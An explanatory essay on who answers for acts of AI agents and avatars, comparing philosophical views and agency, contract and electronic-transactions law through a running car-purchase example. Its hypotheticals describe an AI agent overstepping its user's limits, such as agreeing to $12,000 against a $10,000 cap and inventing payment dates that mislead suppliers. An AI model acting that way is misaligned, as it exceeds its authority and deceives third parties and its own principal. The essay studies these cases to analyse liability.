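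She has a good reason to give up this control, since people delegate a process to get a better result. A busy executive, for example, gains influence over three meetings by letting avatars speak in two of them. OwnYourAI calls this the "proxy-control paradox", in which the user gains control over outcomes by giving up control over the process.

Sweeney and Constantinescu may be talking about different kinds of responsibility, in which case they disagree less than they seem to. Bill doesn't control John's hand either, and he may have no idea how John will vote if a candidate withdraws. That is a good reason not to blame Bill, but he still has to answer for the vote. Sweeney's argument is strongest as a claim about who has to answer for an act, and Constantinescu's as a claim about who deserves blame for it, so both can be right about the same act.

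Even when we consider only blame, the proxy gap is narrower than it first looks. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but we can blame him for setting off exhausted. Similarly, a user who turns off all approval requests can't excuse herself by saying that nobody asked her. There is a gap only if her earlier decisions were also reasonable.

According to OwnYourAI's summary, four conditions could together close the gap: the user understands and agrees to the arrangement, the language model has learned from her personal data, she has a right to veto what the avatar does, and she achieves control over the outcome. These conditions are sensible, but they fit an assistant that works under supervision much better than an avatar that attends a meeting in someone's absence, because an executive who is speaking in another room can't use her veto. The last condition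 also seems to exclude the cases that worry Sweeney, in which an avatar does something its user would never have done. The user has presumably not achieved control over the outcome in those cases, so the conditions wouldn't make her responsible for it.

### Could an avatar be part of you?

Both sides assume that the avatar is separate from its user. The title of *Avatars as Parts: A Reply to Sweeney* (2025) suggests that an avatar is part of its user rather than a proxy. If that were right, the avatar's acts would be the user's own in the same way that waving her hand is, and there would be no need to explain how they become hers.

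This view is plausible for Zoom's live avatars, which only copy what their users do. It is much less plausible for an agent that answers email while its user is asleep. The agent's provider can change its behavior overnight, which nobody can do to the user's hand.

Even if the avatar were part of the user, that wouldn't be enough to make her responsible for what it did. Your leg is part of you, but if it kicks someone during a seizure, you didn't kick him. We would still have to ask whether the user controlled what her avatar did, so the parts view faces the same problem that Constantinescu raised.

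### Answering for the choice of proxy

A middle position is that principals deserve blame for how they choose, instruct and supervise a proxy, but not for each thing it does. Amira would then be to blame for the broken promise if she did something wrong herself, such as using the agent after reading that it invents payment dates, telling it to say whatever would keep suppliers quiet, or giving it careful instructions but not looking at its messages for a month. She would not be to blame if she chose a well-tested agent, told it not to make commitments and checked it regularly.

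She should still tell the supplier quickly that the date was wrong, apologise, and perhaps help with any trouble it caused, because he relied on a message from her account. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We try to comfort the driver by telling him he isn't to blame, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a passer-by. Amira's case is far less serious, but she too has a connection to the harm that a stranger doesn't have, even if she deserves no blame for it.

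The same standard applies to Bill and John. Bill can rely on John to notice that a vote has become corrupt or absurd. Software has no conscience, so a principal who uses it has to do more to catch such problems herself, by setting limits and checking the results.

Scale makes the position harder to apply. Suppose Amira knows that her agent will mislead roughly ten suppliers a month. Although she can't foresee which ones, she can't treat each case as an unforeseeable accident. By using the agent, she has decided that her convenience justifies misleading ten suppliers a month, and the suppliers are entitled to ask her to defend that decision.

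With that addition, the middle position seems better than either extreme. On this view, people aren't to blame for things they couldn't reasonably have prevented, but they can't escape blame by choosing not to know what their proxies do. Nobody deserves blame for some of the remaining harms, but that also happens with human proxies, when an honest and careful person makes a mistake.

### Acts that lose their point

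Some acts go wrong when a proxy performs them, even if the proxy does exactly what the principal would have done. Danaher and another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, take account of this in their "minimally viable permissibility principle" for digital duplicates, by which they mean partial recreations of real people that can act at least somewhat independently. They argue that using a duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions:

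1. The person it copies has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
2. It does at least some good.
3. The people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
4. Someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
5. The situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

The conditions are meant to be sufficient, so a duplicate that fails one of them isn't automatically wrong. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that the fourth is the hardest to meet, because digital copies are easy to share and hard to destroy. The third can be met even if a patient who knows that she is talking to her doctor's avatar had no choice about it, since the principle requires the doctor's consent but not hers.

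Their example for the fifth condition is someone who is too busy to talk to his spouse in the evening and sends a duplicate instead. The duplicate might be an excellent listener, but the spouse wanted him to be the one listening. They accept that such expectations can change. Hiring someone to mourn at your parents' funeral is a way of showing respect in some cultures, including modern Taiwan, though it might seem disrespectful.

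The fifth condition covers two kinds of case. In the first, the act fails with any proxy, human or AI. If you have hurt a friend, for example, an apology has to express your own regret. A messenger can deliver an apology you wrote, just as, in Edlich and Vandieken's example, someone can greet your grandmother on your behalf. But if a proxy decides on its own that you are sorry, your friend learns nothing about whether you are.

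Promises are similar, but a proxy can sometimes make them. An authorized lawyer can sign a contract that binds her client. A personal promise, such as to be at a friend's bedside after an operation, matters because the person making it has decided to come. If her AI agent makes the promise without asking her, the friend may rely on a decision that nobody has made. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions, promises and orders always create commitments and entitlements between people, so chatbots open a new kind of responsibility gap when they produce them. The principal can close the gap by adopting the promise as her own, but only once she finds out about it.

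Breaking bad news is an act of the other kind, for which a human proxy may be acceptable but software may not. Sweeney's doctor sends an avatar so that she can meet her responsibility with less of the emotional burden. An avatar could meet the part of that responsibility that involves passing on information, but patients often also need someone who understands what the news means to them. A colleague could take the doctor's place because he can understand this too. With an avatar, the patient would hear the same words but have no one there who understands.

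The right answer depends on the setting. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, argue that we should treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts rather than as general-purpose technology. They want us to weigh authenticity among other values, and they allow it to count for more in some fields than in others. The co-authors include Sweeney, Constantinescu and Nyholm, so people who disagree about who is responsible for an avatar can still agree on how to decide where to use one. A hospital might, for example, let an avatar explain a treatment schedule but have a doctor deliver the diagnosis.

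## How does the law share risk between a person and a human proxy?

The law of agency determines who bears the loss when a human proxy does something the principal didn't want. Most of its rules depend on what the principal said and did, and on what other people could reasonably conclude from those words and actions.

Suppose Nora wants a used car but has no time to look for one. She asks her friend Tom to buy one for her and tells him to pay at most $10,000. Tom agrees, in Nora's name, to buy Ruth's car for $12,000. Does Nora have to buy it, and if so, who pays the extra $2,000?

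Most of the answers for American law come from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the summary that defines agency as a relationship of consent and control. English courts usually reach similar results, but a few differences would matter to Nora.

### Agreeing to act for someone

Nora and Tom both have to consent, but they usually don't need a contract or a document, and she doesn't have to pay him. In an example from Kleinberger's *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011), an owner writes to a broker asking him to sell her land, and he agrees to act for her by putting up a "For Sale" sign. Nora and Tom can't avoid the consequences by declaring that they are not principal and agent, because courts look at the actual relationship.

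Courts also look at what people said and did rather than what they privately meant, so someone who gives careless instructions can become a principal by accident and bears the risk that others will follow them. When Henry II complained about Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, and asked whether nobody would rid him of the man, four barons took it as a request and killed Becket. Kleinberger thinks the barons acted as Henry's agents, even if he never wanted Becket dead, because they interpreted his words reasonably.

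Because Tom acts under Nora's control, she can give him further instructions and withdraw his authority whenever she likes. If she had promised to keep him on for a month, ending the arrangement early might break that promise, but his authority would still end once he had notice.

### What Nora authorised

A human agent has actual authority to do what he sincerely and reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has said or done. In one of Kleinberger's examples, Bernice asks Joe to fetch another round of drinks during happy hour and charge it to her. Joe reaches the bar and finds that happy hour is over. He can't assume that she will pay full price until he checks with her and she waves him on.

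Actual authority covers acts that are "necessary or incidental" to what the principal wants, according to the Restatement provision reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*. Tom can presumably test-drive the car, although Nora never mentioned it. But clear instructions override anything he might otherwise infer, so he has no actual authority to pay $12,000, however good the car is.

If Nora had said nothing about the price, Tom would face one of Sweeney's epistemic gaps. An official comment on the Restatement, which Kleinberger quotes, requires a human agent to interpret his instructions in light of what he knows about the principal's purposes. He may not use gaps in those instructions to benefit himself or somebody else, so Tom couldn't treat Nora's silence as permission to buy his brother's sports car.

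Under the American Law Institute's rules, a human agent's authority also ends when the situation has changed and he should realise that the principal would no longer agree to what he is about to do. This partly answers Sweeney's question about the candidate who turns out to be a fraud. If the proxy has read the news and should realise that the voter would have changed her mind, he no longer has actual authority to vote for the candidate. He can't work out from the rule whom she would prefer, but she has grounds for complaint if he ignores an obvious change.

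A human agent has to stay reachable, too. Suppose Nora texts Tom to call off the purchase, and he misses the message because he let his phone run out of battery. If they normally communicate by text, he loses his authority anyway, because he had reason to know about the new instruction. Kleinberger reaches the same result in a similar case about a shipment of whale blubber.

### What Ruth had reason to believe

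Tom can sometimes bind Nora to a deal with Ruth that Nora told him not to make. He has apparent authority if Ruth reasonably believes that Nora has authorised him and her belief is traceable to something Nora said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief that comes from the principal's conduct. Actual authority depends on the human agent's belief, and apparent authority depends on the third party's.

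If Ruth knew about the $10,000 limit, she had no reason to believe that Tom was allowed to pay more. So Nora doesn't have to buy the car, and nobody pays the extra $2,000 because there is no sale. Nora can't insist on buying the car for $10,000 either, since Ruth never agreed to that price.

Now suppose Nora has emailed Ruth to say, "Tom is buying a car for me, and I'm happy with any price he agrees." Ruth can hold Nora to the full $12,000. Nora can then claim her loss from Tom, because he broke his duty to stay within his actual authority. The loss may be less than $2,000. If the car is worth $11,000, Tom could argue that she has overpaid by only $1,000, and she could reply that she never wanted to spend so much on a car. If Tom has no money, she bears the loss herself.

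A principal can create apparent authority without writing an email like that. Kleinberger describes a building's owner who has several times paid a firm for roof repairs that the caretaker ordered. The owner can't refuse to pay the firm for the next job by arguing that the caretaker had no authority. Giving someone a job may be enough. If a dry cleaner's clerk promises to have a suit ready by tomorrow, the shop probably has to keep the promise, even if the owner had forbidden the clerk to make it, because customers expect clerks to tell them when their clothes will be ready.

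But Tom can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. If he tells Ruth that he can spend whatever he likes, and Nora has done nothing to support this, the deal doesn't bind Nora. Without this rule, any stranger could commit her to a purchase. The rule can be hard on third parties. In another of Kleinberger's examples, a conman with fake brochures sells a customer burial insurance and takes a $100 down payment. However convincing the brochures were, the customer has no claim against the company the conman pretended to represent.

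An exception applies when a human agent accurately describes his authority while he has it. Suppose a rodeo company authorises a buyer to pay up to $2,500 for a horse, and she tells a rancher her limit. The company later lowers the limit to $1,700 but doesn't tell the rancher. If she then agrees to pay him $2,200, Kleinberger thinks the rancher should be able to hold the company to the deal. Apparent authority can also outlast a human agent's dismissal. A principal who lowers a limit or dismisses a proxy should therefore tell the people the proxy has been dealing with.

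There are two reasons for Nora to bear the risk even though Tom was the one who disobeyed. According to Singapore Law Watch, business would be slower and more expensive if people always had to check a human agent's actual authority. According to Alexi's *Contract Formation the Principal and the Third Party*, one of two innocent people has to suffer for what the human agent did, and the principal may have had a better chance to find out whether the agent was trustworthy. Both reasons apply to Nora, because she knew Tom and could have told Ruth about the limit in one message.

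Courts differ on whether Ruth must also have lost something by relying on appearances. The Restatement doesn't require it, but the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.6 Apparent Agency*, does, and English courts have traditionally asked whether the third party changed her position because of what the principal said or did. Kleinberger doubts that this matters much in practice, since people who have lost nothing rarely sue. Ruth could usually meet the test by showing that she had turned away another buyer.

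A hidden principal can be liable too. In the English case *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), the owners of a beerhouse had forbidden their manager to buy cigars on credit. He bought some anyway, and the owners had to pay the supplier, who hadn't known they existed. English lawyers have heavily criticised the decision, but the American Law Institute takes a similar position, that a hidden principal can't rely on secret limits on an agent's authority that would surprise someone who knew the principal existed.

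### When only Tom is to blame

If Nora isn't bound, Ruth may still have a claim against Tom. Someone who makes a contract in another person's name implicitly promises that he has authority to make it. Lawyers call this a warranty of authority, and Ham, in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, explains that it arises automatically. The doctrine goes back to *Collen v Wright* (1857), an English case in which a land agent signed a farm lease for an owner who hadn't authorised it.

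Suppose Ruth believed Tom's claim that he could spend whatever he liked. When Nora refuses to pay, Ruth sells the car to someone else for $10,500. Tom owes her the $1,500 she lost when the deal with Nora fell through. He would owe nothing if Ruth had known about the limit, if he had warned her that he might lack authority, or if Nora had approved the purchase afterwards.

Under English law, a human agent can be liable for acting without authority even if he honestly believed he had it. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors went on defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had lost mental capacity, which had ended their authority. The English Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs. American law would treat such a case differently. The American Law Institute holds that a client's incapacity ends a human agent's authority only when the agent has notice that the incapacity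 is permanent or that a court has found the client to lack capacity. Germany's civil code protects a human agent who makes an honest mistake by requiring him to compensate the third party only for losses suffered through relying on him.

The warranty mainly protects Ruth, but it also helps Nora. If Ruth can recover her loss from Tom, she has less reason to argue that Nora authorised the purchase.

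### Keeping the car

Suppose the purchase doesn't bind Nora, but Tom brings the car home and she likes it. She can approve the deal, which lawyers call ratification. The law then treats Tom as if he had authority from the start.

In *Ratification*, the legal scholar Deborah DeMott explains that this works only if the principal knows all the material facts. If Tom has let Nora think that the car cost $10,000, she hasn't approved a price of $12,000 by driving it to work. If she learns the real price and keeps driving, a court can infer that she approved it. If she only left the car in the driveway for a few days while she thought about it, she might still be able to argue that she didn't. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, calls for "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve what the human agent did.

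Nora generally can't accept the car and reject the price, because Ruth would then be bound to a deal she never made. DeMott reports that most legal systems don't allow partial ratification against a third party, though Dutch law sometimes does. Nora also has to accept the consequences of how Tom got the deal, so if he lied to Ruth during the negotiations, Ruth may be able to use the lie against Nora.

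So Nora pays the full $12,000 if she keeps the car. Whether she can recover anything from Tom depends on where she lives. In the United States, a person who ratifies a deal normally gives up any claim against the human agent who made it. The Supreme Court of California applied this rule even to a woman who had ratified forgeries, holding that she couldn't claim damages from the man responsible (*8 Cal.3d 67*). English law would let Nora approve the purchase as far as Ruth is concerned and still keep her claim against Tom.

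American law makes an exception for a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss. DeMott gives the example of a human agent who lends his principal's money without authority to a borrower who then goes bankrupt. The principal can claim the money in the bankruptcy without forgiving the agent. For a similar reason, if Nora's email had already bound her to buy the car, she shouldn't lose her claim against Tom by keeping it, since she would have to pay for it anyway.

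DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option. If used car prices rise while Nora is deciding, she can take the deal, and if they fall, she can refuse it. Ruth has no such choice if she has to wait for Nora's answer. American law lets Ruth withdraw before Nora ratifies. English law doesn't, because ratification takes effect from the day Tom made the deal and overrides her withdrawal. Under German law, Ruth can demand an answer, and Nora loses the right to ratify if she doesn't reply within two weeks.

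The law limits whose acts people can ratify. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a lawsuit against five companies over an unlawful advertising text message. The court rejected the claim that the companies had ratified the message, because the sender had not acted as their agent. If Tom had bought the car in his own name without mentioning a principal, Nora could ratify the purchase under the Restatement but not under English law.

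### Expenses and accidents

Nora also takes on some of Tom's risks. A Restatement rule that the Supreme Court of Mississippi quotes in *General American Life Insurance Company v. Stephen McCraw* requires a principal to reimburse a human agent for payments within the agent's actual authority and for losses that the principal should fairly bear. If Tom spends $60 of his own money on an inspection that Nora asked for, she owes him $60. If he also puts in $2,000 of his own to complete the purchase, he generally can't claim it back as an authorised expense. He might recover it if the payment benefited her and he wasn't meddling in her affairs.

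Suppose Tom carelessly hits a cyclist during the test drive. Tom is liable, but Nora normally isn't unless he counts as her employee, which depends on whether she has the right to control how he does the work. The Colorado Judicial Branch similarly describes an employer as someone who can direct the manner in which an employee works. Tom could count as an employee even though he is working for free. A personal assistant following Nora's detailed instructions might qualify, but a friend who decides for himself where to look for cars and how to test them probably wouldn't.

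An employer isn't liable for everything an employee does. Under the American Law Institute's rules, she isn't liable for an "independent course of conduct" that he doesn't intend to serve any purpose of hers. John's fight at the council meeting would almost certainly count as one, even if he were Bill's employee. English courts ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the work the employee was authorised to do. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

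### What Tom owes Nora

Because Tom is Nora's agent, she doesn't have to write a rule against everything he might do to her disadvantage. He must be loyal to her, so he can't secretly sell her his own car or take a commission from Ruth. He must keep her confidences, so he can't tell Ruth how much Nora is willing to pay. He must also obey her lawful instructions, take reasonable care, and pass on information she would want, such as a crash in the car's history.

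Nora can consent to Tom doing something that would otherwise be disloyal, but he must first act in good faith and tell her the facts that would affect her judgement. Her consent must also cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of their arrangement. A vague statement on the first day that she doesn't mind conflicts of interest wouldn't be enough.

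Even a friend doing an unpaid favour can be liable for carelessness. In the English case *Chaudhry v Prabhakar* (1989), a woman who knew little about cars asked a friend to find her a second-hand one that hadn't been in an accident. He recommended a Volkswagen without asking why its bonnet had been repaired. The car turned out to be unroadworthy, and he had to compensate her. However, his lawyers had accepted that he owed her a duty of care, and one judge doubted whether they should have.

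If Tom breaks a duty, Nora can claim compensation for her loss. If he made a secret profit, she can claim that as well, even if she lost nothing. For example, if Ruth gives him $300 for steering Nora towards Ruth's car, he has to hand the money over to Nora even if the car was worth what she paid. Kleinberger applies the same rule to a human agent who discovers a business opportunity while working for someone and takes it for herself without asking. The rule removes much of the temptation to cheat, because a disloyal human agent who gets caught can't keep what she gained.

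Nora can also stop using Tom. In *Boston Deep Sea Fishing v Ansell* (1888), a company dismissed its managing director and later discovered that he had taken a secret commission from a shipbuilder. The English Court of Appeal held that the commission justified the dismissal. Tom isn't Nora's employee, but she can tell their friends what he did, so he also has something to lose.

### Powers of attorney and personal acts

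Ordinary authority ends when the principal permanently loses the capacity to make decisions, which may be when she most needs someone to act for her. A power of attorney, a document that gives someone authority to act for the principal, can provide for that authority to continue or begin when she loses capacity. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney must be officially registered before anyone can use it.

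Even a broad power of attorney may not allow gifts. Gifts are risky because they benefit other people at the principal's expense, and the proxy may be one of those people. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have adopted, requires the document to expressly permit them. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, allows someone managing another person's property to make reasonable gifts on customary occasions, such as a grandchild's birthday, and reasonable donations to charities that person might have supported. Anything larger needs a court's approval.

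There are also things that a proxy generally can't do at all. If the law doesn't allow people to delegate an act, then a human agent's performance of it doesn't count as the principal's. The American Law Institute leaves it to other laws to say which acts these are, and the answers vary:

- **Wills.** Under England's Wills Act 1837, someone else can sign a will for the person making it, but only in her presence and at her direction. The helper doesn't decide who inherits. A court can make a will for someone who lacks capacity, but the holder of her power of attorney can't.
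- **Public votes.** British voters can appoint a proxy, while American states generally don't allow proxy voting in public elections. The holder of an English power of attorney can't use it to vote for the person who granted it.
- **Sworn testimony.** A witness has to take the oath herself and speak from her own knowledge. A proxy could only repeat what she had told him.

These rules matter less for the car than for Sweeney's medical examples. A healthcare proxy, who can make decisions about treatment, must be an adult in New York, an individual in California, and an individual aged 18 or over in England and Wales. A company in England and Wales can sometimes manage someone's property under a power of attorney, but it can't make decisions about their health. Legislators probably weren't thinking about AI agents when they wrote these laws, but the wording excludes them.

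### Which protections need a person?

Several of Nora's protections are worth only as much as Tom can pay. The economist Rasmusen (2004) thinks agency law is most interesting when the human agent can't pay, or when making him bear the risk would be inefficient. The loss then has to fall on the principal or the third party. If Tom has $500 in savings, Nora's $2,000 claim and Ruth's $1,500 claim are both mostly worthless.

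A human agent with little money still has reasons to be careful. A court may be able to take part of his future wages, and he can lose his job or his friends' trust. If software had agreed to pay Ruth $12,000, none of these reasons would have applied, and Nora would have had to seek compensation from someone else. But some of Nora's protections don't depend on Tom. For example, Ruth's knowledge of the limit protects Nora whether a person or software made the deal.

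| Protection for the principal | Does it work only because the proxy is a person? |
|---|---|
| A third party who knows the proxy's limits can't hold the principal to a deal that exceeds them | No |
| The proxy can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it | No |
| The principal can choose whether to approve an unauthorised deal | No |
| The principal can withdraw the proxy's authority | No, though she may have to tell third parties |
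| The proxy must interpret unclear instructions in line with the principal's purposes | Yes: legal duties |
| The proxy must be loyal, obedient and careful, keep confidences and disclose what he learns | Yes: legal duties |
| The principal can claim compensation from a proxy who exceeds his authority | Yes: legal duties and assets |
| The principal can claim the proxy's secret profits | Yes: legal duties and assets |
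| A third party can claim against the proxy if he had no authority | Yes: legal duties and assets |
| The proxy risks his job and his good name if he behaves badly | Yes: reputation |
| An employer isn't liable when an employee acts purely for his own purposes | Yes: he needs purposes of his own |
| Nobody else can make the principal's will or testify in her place | No |

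## Who is legally bound when an AI agent acts for someone?

If Nora uses an AI agent instead of Tom, the deal it makes with Ruth will usually bind Nora. It may bind her even when a deal made by Tom would not.

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. Courts therefore have to apply older rules about contracts, carelessness, computer crime and defective products. Nobody can sue the software itself, so courts must decide which of the people and companies involved are liable. These may include the developer of the model, the company that sold the agent, and the person who gave it a task and a password.

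### Is the software a tool or an agent?

In an official comment on its 2006 Restatement, the American Law Institute says that computer programs are instruments of the people who use them. Nora's AI agent would then have the same legal status as her email program, and she would be bound by its agreement to buy the car. The best argument for this view is that it protects people like Ruth, who can't see Nora's instructions and have nobody else to hold to the deal. But it can be harsh on users because, as Dickinson Wright observes, they can't argue that a tool was pursuing its own purposes, as employers sometimes can about employees.

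Some scholars would apply agency law to software directly. Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* that the Institute qualified its comment with the words "at present" and cited only one article in support. He also cites scholars who disagree with the Institute, including Matthew Scherer, who argues that agency law already deals with intermediaries who use discretion and sometimes act against their principals' instructions. If agency law covered software, Nora's $10,000 limit would matter as much as it did with Tom.

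In a passage from *We, the Robots?* (2021) quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful just when software becomes hardest to control. The law can excuse a principal whose human agent exceeds his authority because the agent is responsible instead, but software can't take that responsibility. If Nora's AI agent invented a bigger budget and agency law excused Nora, Ruth would lose the sale and have no human agent like Tom to sue for her $1,500.

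This objection is strong from Ruth's point of view. From Nora's, the rule Chesterman criticises is a protection she would have had with a human proxy. So the disagreement is partly about whether Ruth or Nora should bear a loss that Tom would otherwise have borne.

Agency law is also hard to apply directly because actual authority depends on what a human agent believes, and it isn't clear how a court would apply that test to a language model. Kolt, drawing on work by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, mentions a compromise in which the case for agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. But Ruth would then have to find out how autonomous Nora's software was before she knew whether she had sold her car.

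Kolt himself uses agency law as an analogy to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to software, such as unclear authority or an agent that knows more than its user. He doesn't ask how a court should apply the doctrine. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl take a similar approach in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They treat the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering that does both. For example, the threat of a lawsuit may keep Tom within his budget but has no effect on software, whereas a payment system that rejects any order above $10,000 limits both.

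The analogy is a good guide for designers and legislators, but it doesn't settle whether Nora has to buy the car. Some users avoid the question by accepting the loss. Desai and Riedl mention the head of a company whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the prices and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

Another approach is to decide whose act it was without deciding what the software is. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on international trade law adopted in 2024, does this by attributing the software's output to a person (UNCITRAL, 2025). Attribution doesn't give the software legal personality, and other rules then determine who has to pay if something goes wrong. A court could attribute the $12,000 offer to Nora, for example, and still let her out of the deal because Ruth knew it was a mistake.

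This seems the most useful of the four approaches. Like the tool view, it gives Ruth a person to deal with, but Nora's limits can still count. How much they count depends on the rules that come after attribution.

### Contracts that no human read

Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so it covers AI agents even if they aren't agents in the traditional legal sense. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Ohio's version, which the legal database Trellis reproduces, also allows a contract between an electronic agent and an individual, as when Nora's software deals with Ruth.

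The Act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who employs it. But the drafters wrote this in 1999 about programs that could only follow preset instructions. They foresaw that later programs might act autonomously and expected that courts could take this into account.

Section 10 of the Act, which covers errors, mostly helps people who deal with someone else's electronic agent. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while doing so, if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. For example, if Ruth types $1,200 instead of $12,000 and Nora's software accepts at once, Ruth may be able to cancel. Nora has no matching right when her own software makes the mistake, so she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake,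 which section 10 preserves.

Under a similar rule in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract doesn't fail merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so the dispute over whether to treat software as a tool or an agent matters here too. If a court treats it as a tool, the $12,000 offer is plainly attributable to Nora, but if the court borrows from agency law, she can argue that an offer above her limit isn't.

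### An exception for surprises

The Model Law also covers software that does something its user didn't expect. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an action, for example by accepting the rules of an online marketplace. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the software, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. Nora did all three, and her surprise at the outcome doesn't by itself prevent the action from being attributed to her.

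Article 8 then gives her a possible way out. Ruth can't rely on the software's action if two things are true:

1. Nora could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. Ruth knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that Nora didn't expect it.

Both conditions are necessary, and the first makes Article 8 less generous to users than agency law. Suppose Ruth knows about the $10,000 limit, but Nora's software has already overspent twice this month. If Tom had overspent before, Nora would still be free to refuse, because Ruth knew that he had no authority to exceed the limit. With software, Ruth could reply that Nora should have expected it to overspend again. The rule therefore gives users a reason to stop using an agent that has started to misbehave.

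The second condition is easiest to meet when the mistake is absurd. If the software offers $120,000 for an ordinary used car, Ruth ought to realise that something is wrong. But an offer of $12,000 for a car worth $11,000 looks like normal bargaining.

Article 8 applies only if a state enacts the Model Law and chooses to include that article, which is optional. Even then, the parties can agree to exclude it. The commission hesitated to include Article 8 because existing law might already deal with unexpected actions, and a special rule could interfere with established principles. The guide was written with trade in mind, so its guidance is less certain for a private sale between Nora and Ruth, although the article on the law's scope contains no exception for such sales.

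### Nora's car again

Suppose Nora tells her AI agent to spend at most $10,000, and it agrees to pay Ruth $12,000. The table compares the likely results with those for Tom. The last column assumes that a state has enacted the Model Law with Article 8.

| What Ruth knows | Tom makes the deal | An AI agent makes it, under the American statutes | An AI agent makes it, under the Model Law |
|---|---|---|---|
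| She knows about the $10,000 limit | Nora isn't bound | Nora can probably cancel for mistake | Nora isn't bound if she couldn't reasonably have expected the overspending |
| Nora has told her that any price is fine | Nora is bound | Nora is bound | Nora is bound |
| She knows only what the proxy has told her | Nora isn't bound, but Ruth can claim from Tom | Nora is probably bound | Nora is probably bound |

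American courts can let someone out of a contract because of her own mistake if the other side had reason to know about it. This should help Nora when Ruth knows Nora's limit. Ruth could reply that Nora took the risk of mistakes by using software she knew was unreliable. But a court is unlikely to have much sympathy for a seller who knowingly accepts an offer above the buyer's limit.

The last row shows how an AI agent can expose Nora to more risk than Tom would. Tom can't give himself authority by making claims about his budget, but a message from Nora's software counts as a message from Nora. In practice the difference in risk may be smaller. If the software writes from Nora's own email account, Ruth may not know that she is dealing with a proxy. And if Nora had let Tom use that account and sign her name, Ruth could have argued that Nora made him look authorised.

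If the deal the software made binds Nora, she has to claim her loss from the provider rather than from Tom, and the provider's terms may not allow that claim.

### Consumers in Europe

The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts model rules, has written principles for "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers. They begin by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, but she keeps the protection of consumer law even though software did the shopping. The principles aren't legislation, so they can influence courts and lawmakers but not bind them.

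European law already lets consumers undo some mistakes, because someone who buys from a business online can normally cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. If Nora lived in Europe and Ruth were a dealer selling cars online, Nora could return the car without proving anything about her software. The right doesn't apply to purchases from private sellers, and it has exceptions, such as hotel rooms booked for particular dates. It is therefore most useful for ordinary shopping, where consumers are most likely to use an agent.

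Businesses don't generally have this right, but they can negotiate their own rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms they can use. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute's governing bodies had not yet approved.

### What courts have decided

Courts have decided few cases about software that acts for someone. None of the four best-known cases involved an individual whose own AI agent went beyond its instructions, but they give some idea of what such a person could expect.

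In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the company used the software and an individual relied on it. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. This contradicted another page on the airline's website, and Air Canada refused to give him the discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

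This was a final decision on a small claim, and it doesn't bind other courts. It protects people who deal with somebody else's software, but its reasoning also exposes people to liability for software they use themselves. If an airline can't blame its chatbot, Nora probably can't blame her AI agent either. However, the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and a court might expect less care from a private person like Nora than from an airline.

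The Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* is closer to Nora's problem because software made a very bad deal. B2C2, a trading firm, used its own program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at the exchange cut off market data. The exchange's software then bought ether, a cryptocurrency, from B2C2's program on behalf of two customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

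In 2020, a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. Quoine argued that they were void because of a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. Programs don't know anything, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set an extreme price as a precaution for when market data was missing, and the majority found that he hadn't been trying to exploit anyone's mistake. One judge dissented and would have asked whether an honest trader who learned of the circumstances would have immediately recognized a serious error.

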